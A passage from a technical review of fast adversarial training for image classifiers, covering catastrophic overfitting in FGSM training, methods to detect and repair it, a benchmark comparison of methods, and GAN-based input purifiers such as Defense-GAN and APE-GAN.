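Wong and colleagues suggested instead that FGSM training fails because it trains the network almost only on full-size changes, which are too narrow a set of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD during training and then pushing the change to every pixel out to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training and 0.00% with FGSM training. Training only on full-size changes evidently works if the attack takes enough steps to choose the right sign for each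 pixel.

### Detecting the collapse

When FGSM training fails against stronger attacks, an ordinary training log shows no sign of it, because accuracy rises on both FGSM examples and clean images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a run with more frequent checkpoints, the steep part of the fall took 75 batches. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin tended to fail first, some at least 100 batches before the typical image.

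The simplest check, used by Wong and colleagues, is to run PGD regularly on a small batch of training images and stop when accuracy drops. Pan's working definition of collapse is stricter and uses held-out images. It requires accuracy under ten-step PGD to fall by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, with FGSM accuracy still above 30%. The test attack has to be strong enough to detect the collapse. With three PGD steps of 2/255 each, Pan measured robust accuracy rising to 86% during the collapse.

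*SORA* proposes a check that can give some warning by comparing the gradient that produced the attack with the gradient at the finished adversarial example. The code already computes the first, and gets the second by extending the backward pass for the weight update to the pixels, so the check adds almost no computation. On the curve 1 + sin(πδ), the two gradients point in opposite directions. In one FGSM training run, their cosine similarity started to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan saw a comparable decline in the similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, which a check once per epoch would usually miss.

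These checks can miss a failure. One of Pan's runs, with a more elaborate single-step method, finished with 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images, and the similarity between attack directions showed no sign of a problem, but its test-set accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.57%. Monitoring during training is useful for deciding when to stop, but it can't replace testing the final model with a strong attack on fresh images.

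### A learned trigger or drifting weights?

A curved loss explains why FGSM fails as an attack, but not what the network has learned by the time of the collapse, or why training collapses after apparently working for many epochs. Two papers from 2026 offer answers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern, the trigger, in some of the training images so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations contain a faint trigger for each class, and that the network develops a separate pathway that responds to it. Their explanation is similar to Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking, but also covers the loss of robustness.

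Their experiments used single-step methods that start from a non-zero perturbation, mostly on CIFAR-10 and with a large budget of 16/255. In the most direct one, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations resembled their class average. For a ResNet-18 whose attack started from random noise, the results at the end of training were:

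| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 80.80 | 76.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With the penalty | 73.34 | 44.15 | 21.00 | 14.76 |

They also borrowed a method for removing backdoors: after a collapse, they trained the whole network on clean images for one epoch before resuming adversarial training. With the random-start method, all three runs ended stable, with about 15% accuracy under AutoAttack, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back. Adjusting only the early layers failed in all three runs.

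This evidence comes from an intervention, so it is stronger than a correlation, but it does not identify what triggers the collapse. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that collapsed networks contain some weights far from the average size for their layer. Penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse about as well (15.70% under AutoAttack), without using class patterns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented it with a penalty that keeps gradients aligned. If several different penalties all work, each may be preventing the curved loss in a different way.

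Two of Zhao and colleagues' measurements also fit poorly with the trigger account. After the collapse, perturbations from different classes became harder to tell apart, and the measured distance between classes fell to zero. One would expect the opposite if perturbations carried a class trigger. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the separate pathway now dominates the gradient, and say that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. That is possible, but it makes the trigger difficult to observe. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which does not collapse in the same way.

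Pan starts from the weights. Alongside the current weights w, the training code keeps a moving average w̄, which each update shifts by 0.05% of the way towards w. During the collapse of the plain FGSM run, the network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Pan then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

and generated new FGSM examples at each point (this α is a position on the line, unrelated to the mixed loss). He did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

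Pan concludes that the weights can move in a direction that has little effect on the training loss but ruins robustness. Training does almost nothing to prevent this movement, so random variation between batches can carry the weights in that direction. The curves 1 + a·sin(πδ) are a simple example, since a can drift from 0 to 1 without changing the training loss.

To test this, Pan reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. He applied the reset to a stronger single-step method that collapsed in half of its runs without the reset. The timing mattered greatly in two runs that had identical weights up to epoch 18. The one with the 8-point threshold finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. The other had a 10-point threshold, reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%. A reset at a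 fixed epoch gave 49.99%. For that method, moving the weights back prevents the collapse.

It did not fix plain FGSM training, which finished at 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights that the training code already keeps. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which shifts the average too. A persistent bias means that something keeps pushing the weights the same way, so random drift cannot be the whole cause in the case where Pan measured the flat direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence for why training fails to correct the drift than for what starts it.

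The two accounts are partly compatible, because a learned trigger could supply the push, but they conflict over the training loss. Reading the label from the perturbation should make the training task easier, so the loss should fall noticeably, yet Pan found that the collapsed weights had no lower a training loss than the average. That counts against a strong trigger, though label smoothing may weaken this evidence. Pan trained with smoothing, which gives some of the target probability to wrong classes and keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier. If the measured loss includes smoothing, a change of a few per cent could matter more than it appears to.

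Unlike in the four-filter case, the damage seems to be spread across the network rather than confined to a small, separate pathway. When Pan reset the most-changed weight tensors to their values before the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally.

A more decisive test of the trigger would be to add the FGSM perturbation made for a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck. If a collapsed network tends to classify the result as a cat, the perturbation carries the label. If not, the network's high accuracy under FGSM more likely comes from the shape of the loss around each image.

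## Repaired single-step training: methods, robustness and running time

Most repairs to FGSM training keep the single attack step but change where it starts, how long it is, or which loss the training minimises. None of the repairs below adds anything to the deployed model, so the extra time, memory and tuning effort they need is limited to training.

### Random starts and larger noise

Wong and colleagues made the smallest change. Their code moves every pixel by a random amount η between −ε and ε, computes the gradient at that point, and takes one step of size α:

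δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε).

Starting from x + η adds almost no computation, because the gradient there replaces the gradient at x. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts was 44.01% with α = ε and 46.06% with α = 1.25ε, but 0.00% with α = 2ε. Starting from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which belongs to different images, still gave 42.37%. The starting perturbation apparently has to be non-zero, but it doesn't have to be well chosen.

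The step size matters because it affects how far the finished perturbation is from the clean image. For a uniform random start, the mean squared change per pixel works out at

ε²(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6),  with a = α/ε.

At a = 1.25 the typical change is about 0.89ε. At a = 2 every pixel ends up at exactly ±ε, as in plain FGSM, and training collapsed in this setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that random starts help because they shorten the perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. Consistent with this, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM training with a step of only 4/255 does not collapse. But random starts are not enough at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255, training with them gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

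Wong and colleagues described their method as being as effective as PGD training, but PGD did somewhat better in their own results. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12. Random-start FGSM reached 45% in 6.3 minutes and PGD in 17.5, which is the fairest measure of the time saved. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, with a different network. Most of the reduction from that time therefore came from a better learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and the change of network, all of which PGD training can use too.

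Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to check two small MNIST networks against every possible perturbation up to ε = 0.1. The solver verified robustness on 96.8% of images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

N-FGSM, the method in *Make Some Noise*, uses noise that can exceed the budget and does not clip the result around the clean image. With large noise, clipping would remove much of the attack's effect. Suppose noise has moved a pixel by +1.5ε. A gradient step of −ε takes it to 0.5ε, and a step of +ε takes it to 2.5ε, which clipping would cut to ε. The two results would then differ by only 0.5ε instead of 2ε. N-FGSM avoids this by treating the noisy image as the starting image and attacking it with a full step.

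This complicates the explanation based on shorter perturbations. If the noise ranges up to 2ε, the typical total change per pixel is about 1.5ε, well above plain FGSM's ε. Yet N-FGSM is more stable than random-start FGSM, so noise must also help in some other way. *Make Some Noise* also found that larger budgets need stronger noise to prevent collapse.

### Aligned gradients and stored perturbations

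GradAlign adds the penalty λ · (1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss, using Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measure of gradient alignment, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty takes a lot of computation because the weight update has to differentiate a quantity made up of gradients, which requires backpropagating through an earlier backward pass.

FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), starts each attack from a perturbation made earlier in training. Because the weights change gradually, a perturbation that fooled the network in the last epoch is often still partly effective. The new step can build on it, much like a multi-step attack spread over several epochs. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the finished adversarial example.

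The main drawback is memory use. Storing one 32-bit number for every colour value of every CIFAR-10 training image takes about 0.6 GB, and the total grows with the number of images and their resolution. FGSM-UAP uses less memory by storing a small set of universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. LIET is a later method intended to remove label information from the training process and so address the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found.

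### Measuring the curve, or bounding the loss

The method in *SORA* adjusts the step to the shape of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start and p = sign(g) the direction of the step. The loss initially rises along p at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values. After a step of length α, the gradient is g′ and the slope along p is p·g′. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks at

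α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

On the earlier curve 1 + sin(πδ), the slope is π at δ = 0 and −π at δ = 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is exactly where the curve peaks.

*SORA* already compares these two gradients to detect a collapse, so the estimate adds almost no computation, but it is available too late to set the step for the current batch. The method instead keeps a running average of the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ and uses it to set the step for the next batch. It replaces α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02, caps the result at 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the capped value. At ε = 8/255, the maximum step drops below 2ε once the average ratio falls below about 0.68.

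On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its cap almost throughout, so adapting it had little effect. It mattered much more on the medical images of PathMNIST, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for the adaptive method. When the researchers removed the adaptive step size there, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw for each pixel lowered it by only 0.21 points. They also found no settings for the older methods that worked on PathMNIST without significantly worse results on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. A repair that looks reliable on CIFAR-10 may therefore need extensive retuning elsewhere, or fail altogether.

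You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and replace the loss. Let z be the network's raw class scores for a clean image and z′ its scores for the attacked one. As a function of these scores, cross-entropy can curve only so much, which gives the bound

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂².

Training minimises the right-hand side. The gradient ∇L(z) is the predicted probabilities minus the true label's one-hot vector, so computing it takes no extra backward pass, but the network must also process the clean images.

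The bound can be loose. In a two-class model where the first class is correct, an attack that moves the scores from (2, 0) to (0, 0) raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69, but the bound is 1.37. Training on the bound therefore penalises any change in the scores heavily, even if the attack found a poor perturbation. You and Lee found that this usually improved robustness. On CIFAR-10 it raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00%, and training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. FGSM-PGI's accuracy barely changed (48.41% before, 48.35% after), perhaps because the method already penalises changes in output. Random-start FGSM's accuracy fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, and its clean accuracy fell by 13 points. You and Lee attribute this to its often poor adversarial examples, which cause the new loss to smooth the network in the wrong places.

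### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because researchers used different networks, schedules and sometimes extra data. Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to hold these constant. They reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs, with three random seeds and no extra or synthetic data. Every method used the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the similar PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes. The budget was ε = 8/255.

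| Training method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10, time (s) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 1,996 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 8,109 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1 | 1,902 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 1,941 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 5,612 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 35,944 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6 | 1,824 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 10,000 |
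| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 | 2,647 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 11,200 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 2,605 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 11,463 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 2,937 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 15,309 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 6,954 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 7,027 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 28,573 |

FGSM-RS-CS extends random-start FGSM with a penalty on sudden changes in the loss. NuAT uses the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) to penalise differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images across a whole batch.

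N-FGSM gains 10.5 points over plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 in about the same time. GradAlign does no better than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and takes nearly three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign is even slower than PGD training, so it loses the speed advantage that motivates single-step training.

Pan and Yao write that every method used weight averaging, but they also list PGD with averaging as a separate method, so the plain PGD row presumably leaves it out. That row's 44.3% also looks low, since You and Lee's PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached 48.33% on CIFAR-10 with a different learning-rate schedule. Beating 44.3% is therefore a modest result, and PGD with averaging is the better reference. LIET comes within half a point of PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time.

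Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and FGSM-UAP, which both do well here. Separate runs by You and Lee are reassuring about FGSM-UAP. They measured 47.75% for it and 48.41% for FGSM-PGI, a similar gap to the one in the benchmark (49.44% and 49.89%). They did not test LIET.

### Why plain FGSM training does not score zero

Plain FGSM training scores 37.3% under AutoAttack mainly because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images (1,000 for CIFAR-10). By the end of training, plain FGSM models usually have almost no accuracy at this budget even under PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. When Pan repeated the plain FGSM runs in November 2026, all three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, but the benchmark can score a checkpoint from before the collapse.

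Weight averaging probably helps too. Pan looked at the benchmark's 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs. In four of them, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, and in the other seven the averaged weights never collapsed. This gives the selection procedure more good checkpoints to choose from.

The 37.3% is therefore the accuracy of a rescued model, and a developer who deployed the network from epoch 100 should expect accuracy close to zero. The rescue also requires running multi-step attacks regularly, although only on a small set of images. The 1,996-second running time, by contrast, overstates the time needed if the useful part of training ends around epoch 20, because a developer could stop there after about 400 seconds.

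### Harder datasets and the cost frontier

The ranking mostly holds on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The major exception is NuAT, which has the highest score of any single-step method on CIFAR-10 but scores lower than plain FGSM on both harder datasets. FGSM-PGI keeps its accuracy, but its peak memory on Tiny-ImageNet is 18.57 GB, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET and 4.56 GB for plain FGSM.

LIET trades clean accuracy for robustness on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 it classifies 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for PGD with averaging. FGSM-PGI may be the better choice there if memory allows, because its clean accuracy is 56.6% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.35 points lower than LIET's.

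Pan and Yao also plot the frontier of methods that no other method beats on both time and AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it runs from FGSM-RS-CS through FGSM-UAP, LIET and NuAT to PGD with averaging. Accuracy gains quickly shrink relative to the extra time. Going from FGSM-RS-CS to LIET adds 1.35 points and takes 43% more time, while going from LIET to PGD with averaging adds another 0.5 points and takes 2.7 times as long. On CIFAR-100, PGD with averaging is again the most robust and the slowest. On Tiny-ImageNet it is not on the frontier, because LIET scores 0.1 points higher in 40% of the time. That difference is too small to show that LIET is more robust, but PGD's extra training time produced no measurable gain.

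Pan used the same protocol to test the single-step method that he combined with weight resets. The method uses the true labels only for clean images, and two penalties pull its outputs for attacked images towards its outputs for clean ones. AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which matches PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two. Each training step needs three forward passes, so a run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about two hours for PGD.

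Those times do not include tuning. Pan had to set one of the penalties to 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, and using the CIFAR-10 value on CIFAR-100 cut accuracy to 11.2%. *SORA* used the same settings for all its datasets, which is an advantage on a new problem. However, the benchmark does not include its method, so there is no comparison under the same conditions.

### Differences between seeds

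An average over three seeds can hide a run that failed completely. ELLE, which penalises non-linearity in the loss, scored 32.5 ± 25.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give these figures, with no run close to the mean. If so, a developer who trained once would have roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a model with almost no robustness.

Checkpoint selection did not catch this failure. ELLE's accuracy under ten-step PGD was 50.7 ± 3.5%, a spread small enough that none of the three runs can have scored below about 46%. At least one network therefore passed the selection test with almost no real robustness, like Pan's run that scored 7.57% under AutoAttack. A good AutoAttack result from one seed does not guarantee a good result from another.

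Random-start FGSM also varied by ± 5.3 points on CIFAR-10, compared with ± 0.15 for LIET and PGD with averaging. FGSM-PGI, LIET and NuAT are within about 0.2 points of each other on that dataset, so three seeds are too few to show which is best. A few runs without a collapse are also weak evidence of stability. With the resets, Pan's method did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but he notes that this is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

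### Fine-tuning a robust model

All these experiments train a network from random weights. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) report that plain FGSM works much better when the starting network is already robust. They took two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, already adversarially trained on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, and adapted them to five smaller datasets. They updated either all the weights or only a small part of the network, such as the biases or the final layer.

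Fine-tuning with plain FGSM never collapsed at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. For the Swin model, FGSM fine-tuning gave lower accuracy under ten-step PGD than seven-step PGD fine-tuning did, by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher at both. On the Caltech256 dataset, FGSM fine-tuning took an average of 192 minutes and PGD fine-tuning took 776. Under AutoAttack, the two methods differed by 0.5 points or less on two of the datasets, so gradient masking probably does not explain the result.

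On Caltech256 at ε = 8/255, the usual repairs did not improve average robust accuracy, which was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with random starts and 53.68% with GradAlign. GradAlign also took 51% longer.

The saving matters more when fine-tuning itself needs little computation, because the attack then accounts for nearly all of the total. Updating only the final layer requires no gradients for the earlier layers, but an attack still has to backpropagate through the whole network to the pixels. Seven-step PGD made this kind of fine-tuning 16.9 times slower, compared with 6 times slower when all the weights were updated.

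Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting which weights can change helps prevent collapse. The results at larger budgets support this, as full fine-tuning began to collapse at ε = 12/255, while training only the final layer remained stable up to 32/255. FGSM was still a weaker attack to train against than PGD. At 32/255, training the final layer with FGSM gave 5.0% robust accuracy, compared with 10.9% with PGD.

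Starting from a robust model probably matters as well, since full fine-tuning was stable at 8/255 without any restriction on the weights. The evidence for this is less direct, because the model that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch for comparison, which did collapse, was a ResNet-50 and not a transformer. The fourfold saving leaves out the adversarial pre-training, so it applies only if a suitable robust model already exists.

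### World models

A single step has also been enough in robotics, for planning rather than defence. A world model is a network that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. A planner can use gradient descent to find a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach a goal. But gradient descent also finds the model's errors, much as an attack on a classifier does, and may produce a plan that works only in the model.

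Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, fine-tuned world models on FGSM perturbations of the actions and the models' internal state representations. They used Wong and colleagues' random start and 1.25ε step. The share of successful plans rose from 76% to 92% on a block-pushing task and from 42% to 76% on a task with a two-jointed arm.

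More attack steps made little difference:

| Attack during fine-tuning | Maze: success (%) | Maze: minutes per epoch | Wall: success (%) | Wall: minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94 | 120 | 94 | 14 |
| 2-step PGD | 96 | 165 | 90 | 20 |
| 3-step PGD | 94 | 201 | 94 | 24 |

If each of these success rates comes from 50 trials, like Agrawal and colleagues' main results, they differ by only one or two trials. One step may be enough because the planner only needs a smoother loss surface to search, and no attacker is searching for the worst perturbation. The researchers measured planning success, not accuracy under attack, so their result is no evidence that one-step training would protect a world model from an attacker.

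## GAN defences that clean the input before classification

A purifier adds computation to every prediction, while FGSM training and its corrected versions add computation only during training. But some purifiers train only on clean images, so their developers do not have to guess which attack will be used.

### Defense-GAN step by step

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs one round of training and then a search for every image:

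1. The developer trains a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's training images, without labels or adversarial examples, and keeps only the generator G.
2. When an image x arrives, the code draws R random vectors z.
3. From each of them it takes L gradient steps that change z, with G's weights fixed, to reduce the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
4. It keeps the vector z* whose output came closest to x.
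5. The classifier labels G(z*) instead of x.

The method relies on the generator having far fewer inputs than outputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so if z has 128 entries, the images that G can produce form a thin, curved surface in the space of possible images. If G is ideally trained, this surface passes very close to every real image, so replacing a clean image with the nearest point on the surface changes it little. Most directions in pixel space lead away from the surface, so the nearest point to an attacked image should leave out most of the perturbation.

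Suppose, for simplicity, that the generator's outputs fill a flat 128-dimensional slice of the 784-dimensional space. Projecting an attacked image onto the slice removes only the part of the perturbation at right angles to the slice. For a random perturbation, the part that remains has on average 128/784 = 16% of the original squared length, or about 40% of the length. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies entirely within the slice, which projection leaves unchanged because the generator could have produced the attacked image.

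Large perturbations are also harder to remove. With L = 400 and R = 10, accuracy on MNIST FGSM examples transferred from a substitute model fell from 98.6% at ε = 0.1 to 93.1% at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format, it fell from 88.4% to 51.3%. Samangouei and colleagues note that even people find the clothing hard to recognise at ε = 0.3.

The developer can also retrain the classifier on the generator's reconstructions. At L = 200, this raised MNIST accuracy from 97.1% to 98.6% on clean images, but only from 91.6% to 92.1% under attack. Retraining requires running the search on the whole training set, and the code that Samangouei and colleagues released comes with a warning that doing this during training is slow when L is large.

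### Why more steps can bring the perturbation back

The search is trying to match the attacked image, including its perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST with R = 10, a classifier trained on reconstructions, and FGSM examples transferred at ε = 0.3:

| Gradient steps, L | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 50 | 95.7 | 85.2 |
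| 100 | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| 200 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| 400 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 800 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| 1,600 | 99.6 | 90.8 |

As the search gets longer, accuracy on clean inputs keeps rising because the reconstruction is more faithful. Accuracy under attack peaks at about 93% and then falls to 91%. Samangouei and colleagues attribute this fall to the reconstruction retaining some of the adversarial noise.

A linear generator shows why the perturbation comes back late. Gradient descent fits some patterns in the image much faster than others. If each step removes a fraction c of the remaining error in a pattern, the search has fitted a share

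1 − (1 − c)^L

of that pattern after L steps. Take c = 0.05 for the broad strokes of a digit and c = 0.001 for a faint texture that the generator can only just produce. After 100 steps the search has fitted 99% of the strokes and 10% of the texture. After 400 steps it has fitted 33% of the texture, and after 1,600 steps 80%. If the texture is part of the perturbation, stopping early is what keeps most of it out. A real generator is not linear, but the figures in the table follow the same pattern.

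The best stopping point therefore depends on the data and the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was highest at L = 800 (55.2%). Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

Extra starting points helped more than extra steps. With L = 100 steps, accuracy under attack rose from 53.3% with one start to 89.6% with ten and 94.6% with twenty. A single search often gets stuck at a poor match, sometimes presumably at a different digit. Even clean accuracy was only 70.4% with one start. For the same total of 2,000 gradient steps, twenty starts of 100 steps gave 94.6% accuracy under attack, while ten starts of 200 steps gave 92.1%.

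The search can also be used to detect attacks. Clean images should lie closer to the generator's surface than attacked ones, so the operator can reject any image whose final distance ‖G(z*) − x‖₂² exceeds a threshold. This needs no extra computation because the search already calculates the distance. Detection worked best with many steps and starts. It worked less well for small ε, when attacked images are hardly further from the surface than clean ones.

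Samangouei and colleagues reported that Defense-GAN was much more accurate than FGSM training under white-box attacks. They attributed this partly to the search, because an attacker has to backpropagate through all L steps. However, the search may only mask gradients, and later attacks designed for Defense-GAN were far more successful.

### What the search costs

On one NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X, reconstructing one image with L = 200 and R = 10 took 0.675 seconds. At that rate, a million images would take about 188 GPU-hours. Reconstructing 50,000 training images to retrain a classifier would take about nine more hours.

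The time grows in proportion to L, since each step depends on the previous one. The starts can run in parallel, and they added much less:

| Time per image on a GTX TITAN X (s) | L = 50 | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0.137 | 0.273 | 0.543 |
| R = 10 | 0.170 | 0.338 | 0.675 |
| R = 20 | 0.209 | 0.414 | 0.825 |

The setting with 20 starts and 100 steps was both faster (0.414 seconds against 0.675) and more accurate under that attack than the one with 10 starts and 200 steps.

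Extra starts add little time, which also suggests that the GPU had spare capacity. Going from 10 to 20 starts at L = 200 added 0.15 seconds, and ten more starts require the same amount of work as one more image with 10 starts. With large batches, the time might fall towards 0.15 seconds per image, or about 42 GPU-hours per million images. That would help a service that processes images in bulk, but a user who submits a single image would still wait more than half a second.

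The deployed model also gets bigger. The generator's architecture has a fully connected layer with 4,096 outputs, followed by three layers of 5 × 5 filters that produce 256, 128 and finally 1 channel. Its number of weights depends on two details that the architecture tables leave out. Assume that z has 128 entries and that the 4,096 outputs form a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. Leaving out biases, the four layers then have

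128 × 4,096 = 524,288
25 × 256 × 256 = 1,638,400
25 × 256 × 128 = 819,200
25 × 128 × 1 = 3,200

weights, about 3.0 million in all. The length of z makes little difference, since halving it would remove only 0.26 million. The grid matters more, and an 8 × 8 grid with 64 channels would bring the total down to 1.8 million.

The same method gives estimates for the classifiers in the study, with ranges where the count depends on how the convolutions treat the image's edges:

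| Classifier | Estimated weights (millions) | Size of the 3.0-million-weight generator relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| A: two layers of 5 × 5 filters | 0.9–1.7 | 1.7–3.2 times |
| B and F: three convolutional layers | 0.7–0.8 | about 4 times |
| C: two layers of 3 × 3 filters | 1.3–1.7 | 1.8–2.4 times |
| D: fully connected layers only | 0.2 | 15 times |

Adding the purifier makes the deployed model between 3 and 16 times as large, while FGSM training would not increase its size. The increase is still small in absolute terms, because three million 32-bit weights take up only 12 MB.

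The number of times the generator runs is a much bigger problem than its size. If its layers enlarge the image from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7, 14 × 14 and then 28 × 28, one forward pass takes about 67 million multiplications. The backward pass to z takes about the same number, so 2,000 gradient steps take roughly 270 billion. Classifier F needs about 9 million for its one forward pass. On these assumptions, a generator with four times the classifier's weights does about 30,000 times as much arithmetic per prediction.

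### Cleaning in one pass

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) avoids the search by training a generator that takes the attacked image itself, instead of a random vector, and outputs a cleaned version in one forward pass. *MagNet and “Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks”* (2017), a paper on breaking such defences, describes APE-GAN as similar to MagNet, an earlier purifier made from autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it).

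APE-GAN needs pairs of images for training. The developer makes an FGSM example x′ from each clean image x, and the generator learns to turn x′ back into x. Its loss has two parts,

0.7 × (mean squared difference between G(x′) and x) + 0.3 × (adversarial loss).

The first part of the loss rewards an accurate copy. The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell cleaned images from ones that were never attacked, which discourages the generator from producing blurred averages. The discriminator tended to learn faster, so Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice for each discriminator update. Training took 2 epochs on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10, and 30 on a sample of 50,000 ImageNet images.

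APE-GAN's generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only four convolutional layers. If all four use 3 × 3 filters, the MNIST version has about 0.15 million weights, a twentieth of the estimate for Defense-GAN. One pass takes around 7 million multiplications, slightly fewer than classifier F needs. Adding APE-GAN to a classifier of that size would roughly double the arithmetic for each prediction.

The cleaned images were usually easy to classify:

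| Error rate (%) | Clean images | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.8 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, APE-GAN | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 9.9 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, APE-GAN | 10.3 | 26.4 | 19.2 | 30.5 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 22.9 | 72.9 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet, APE-GAN | 24.0 | 40.1 | 45.9 | 26.1 |

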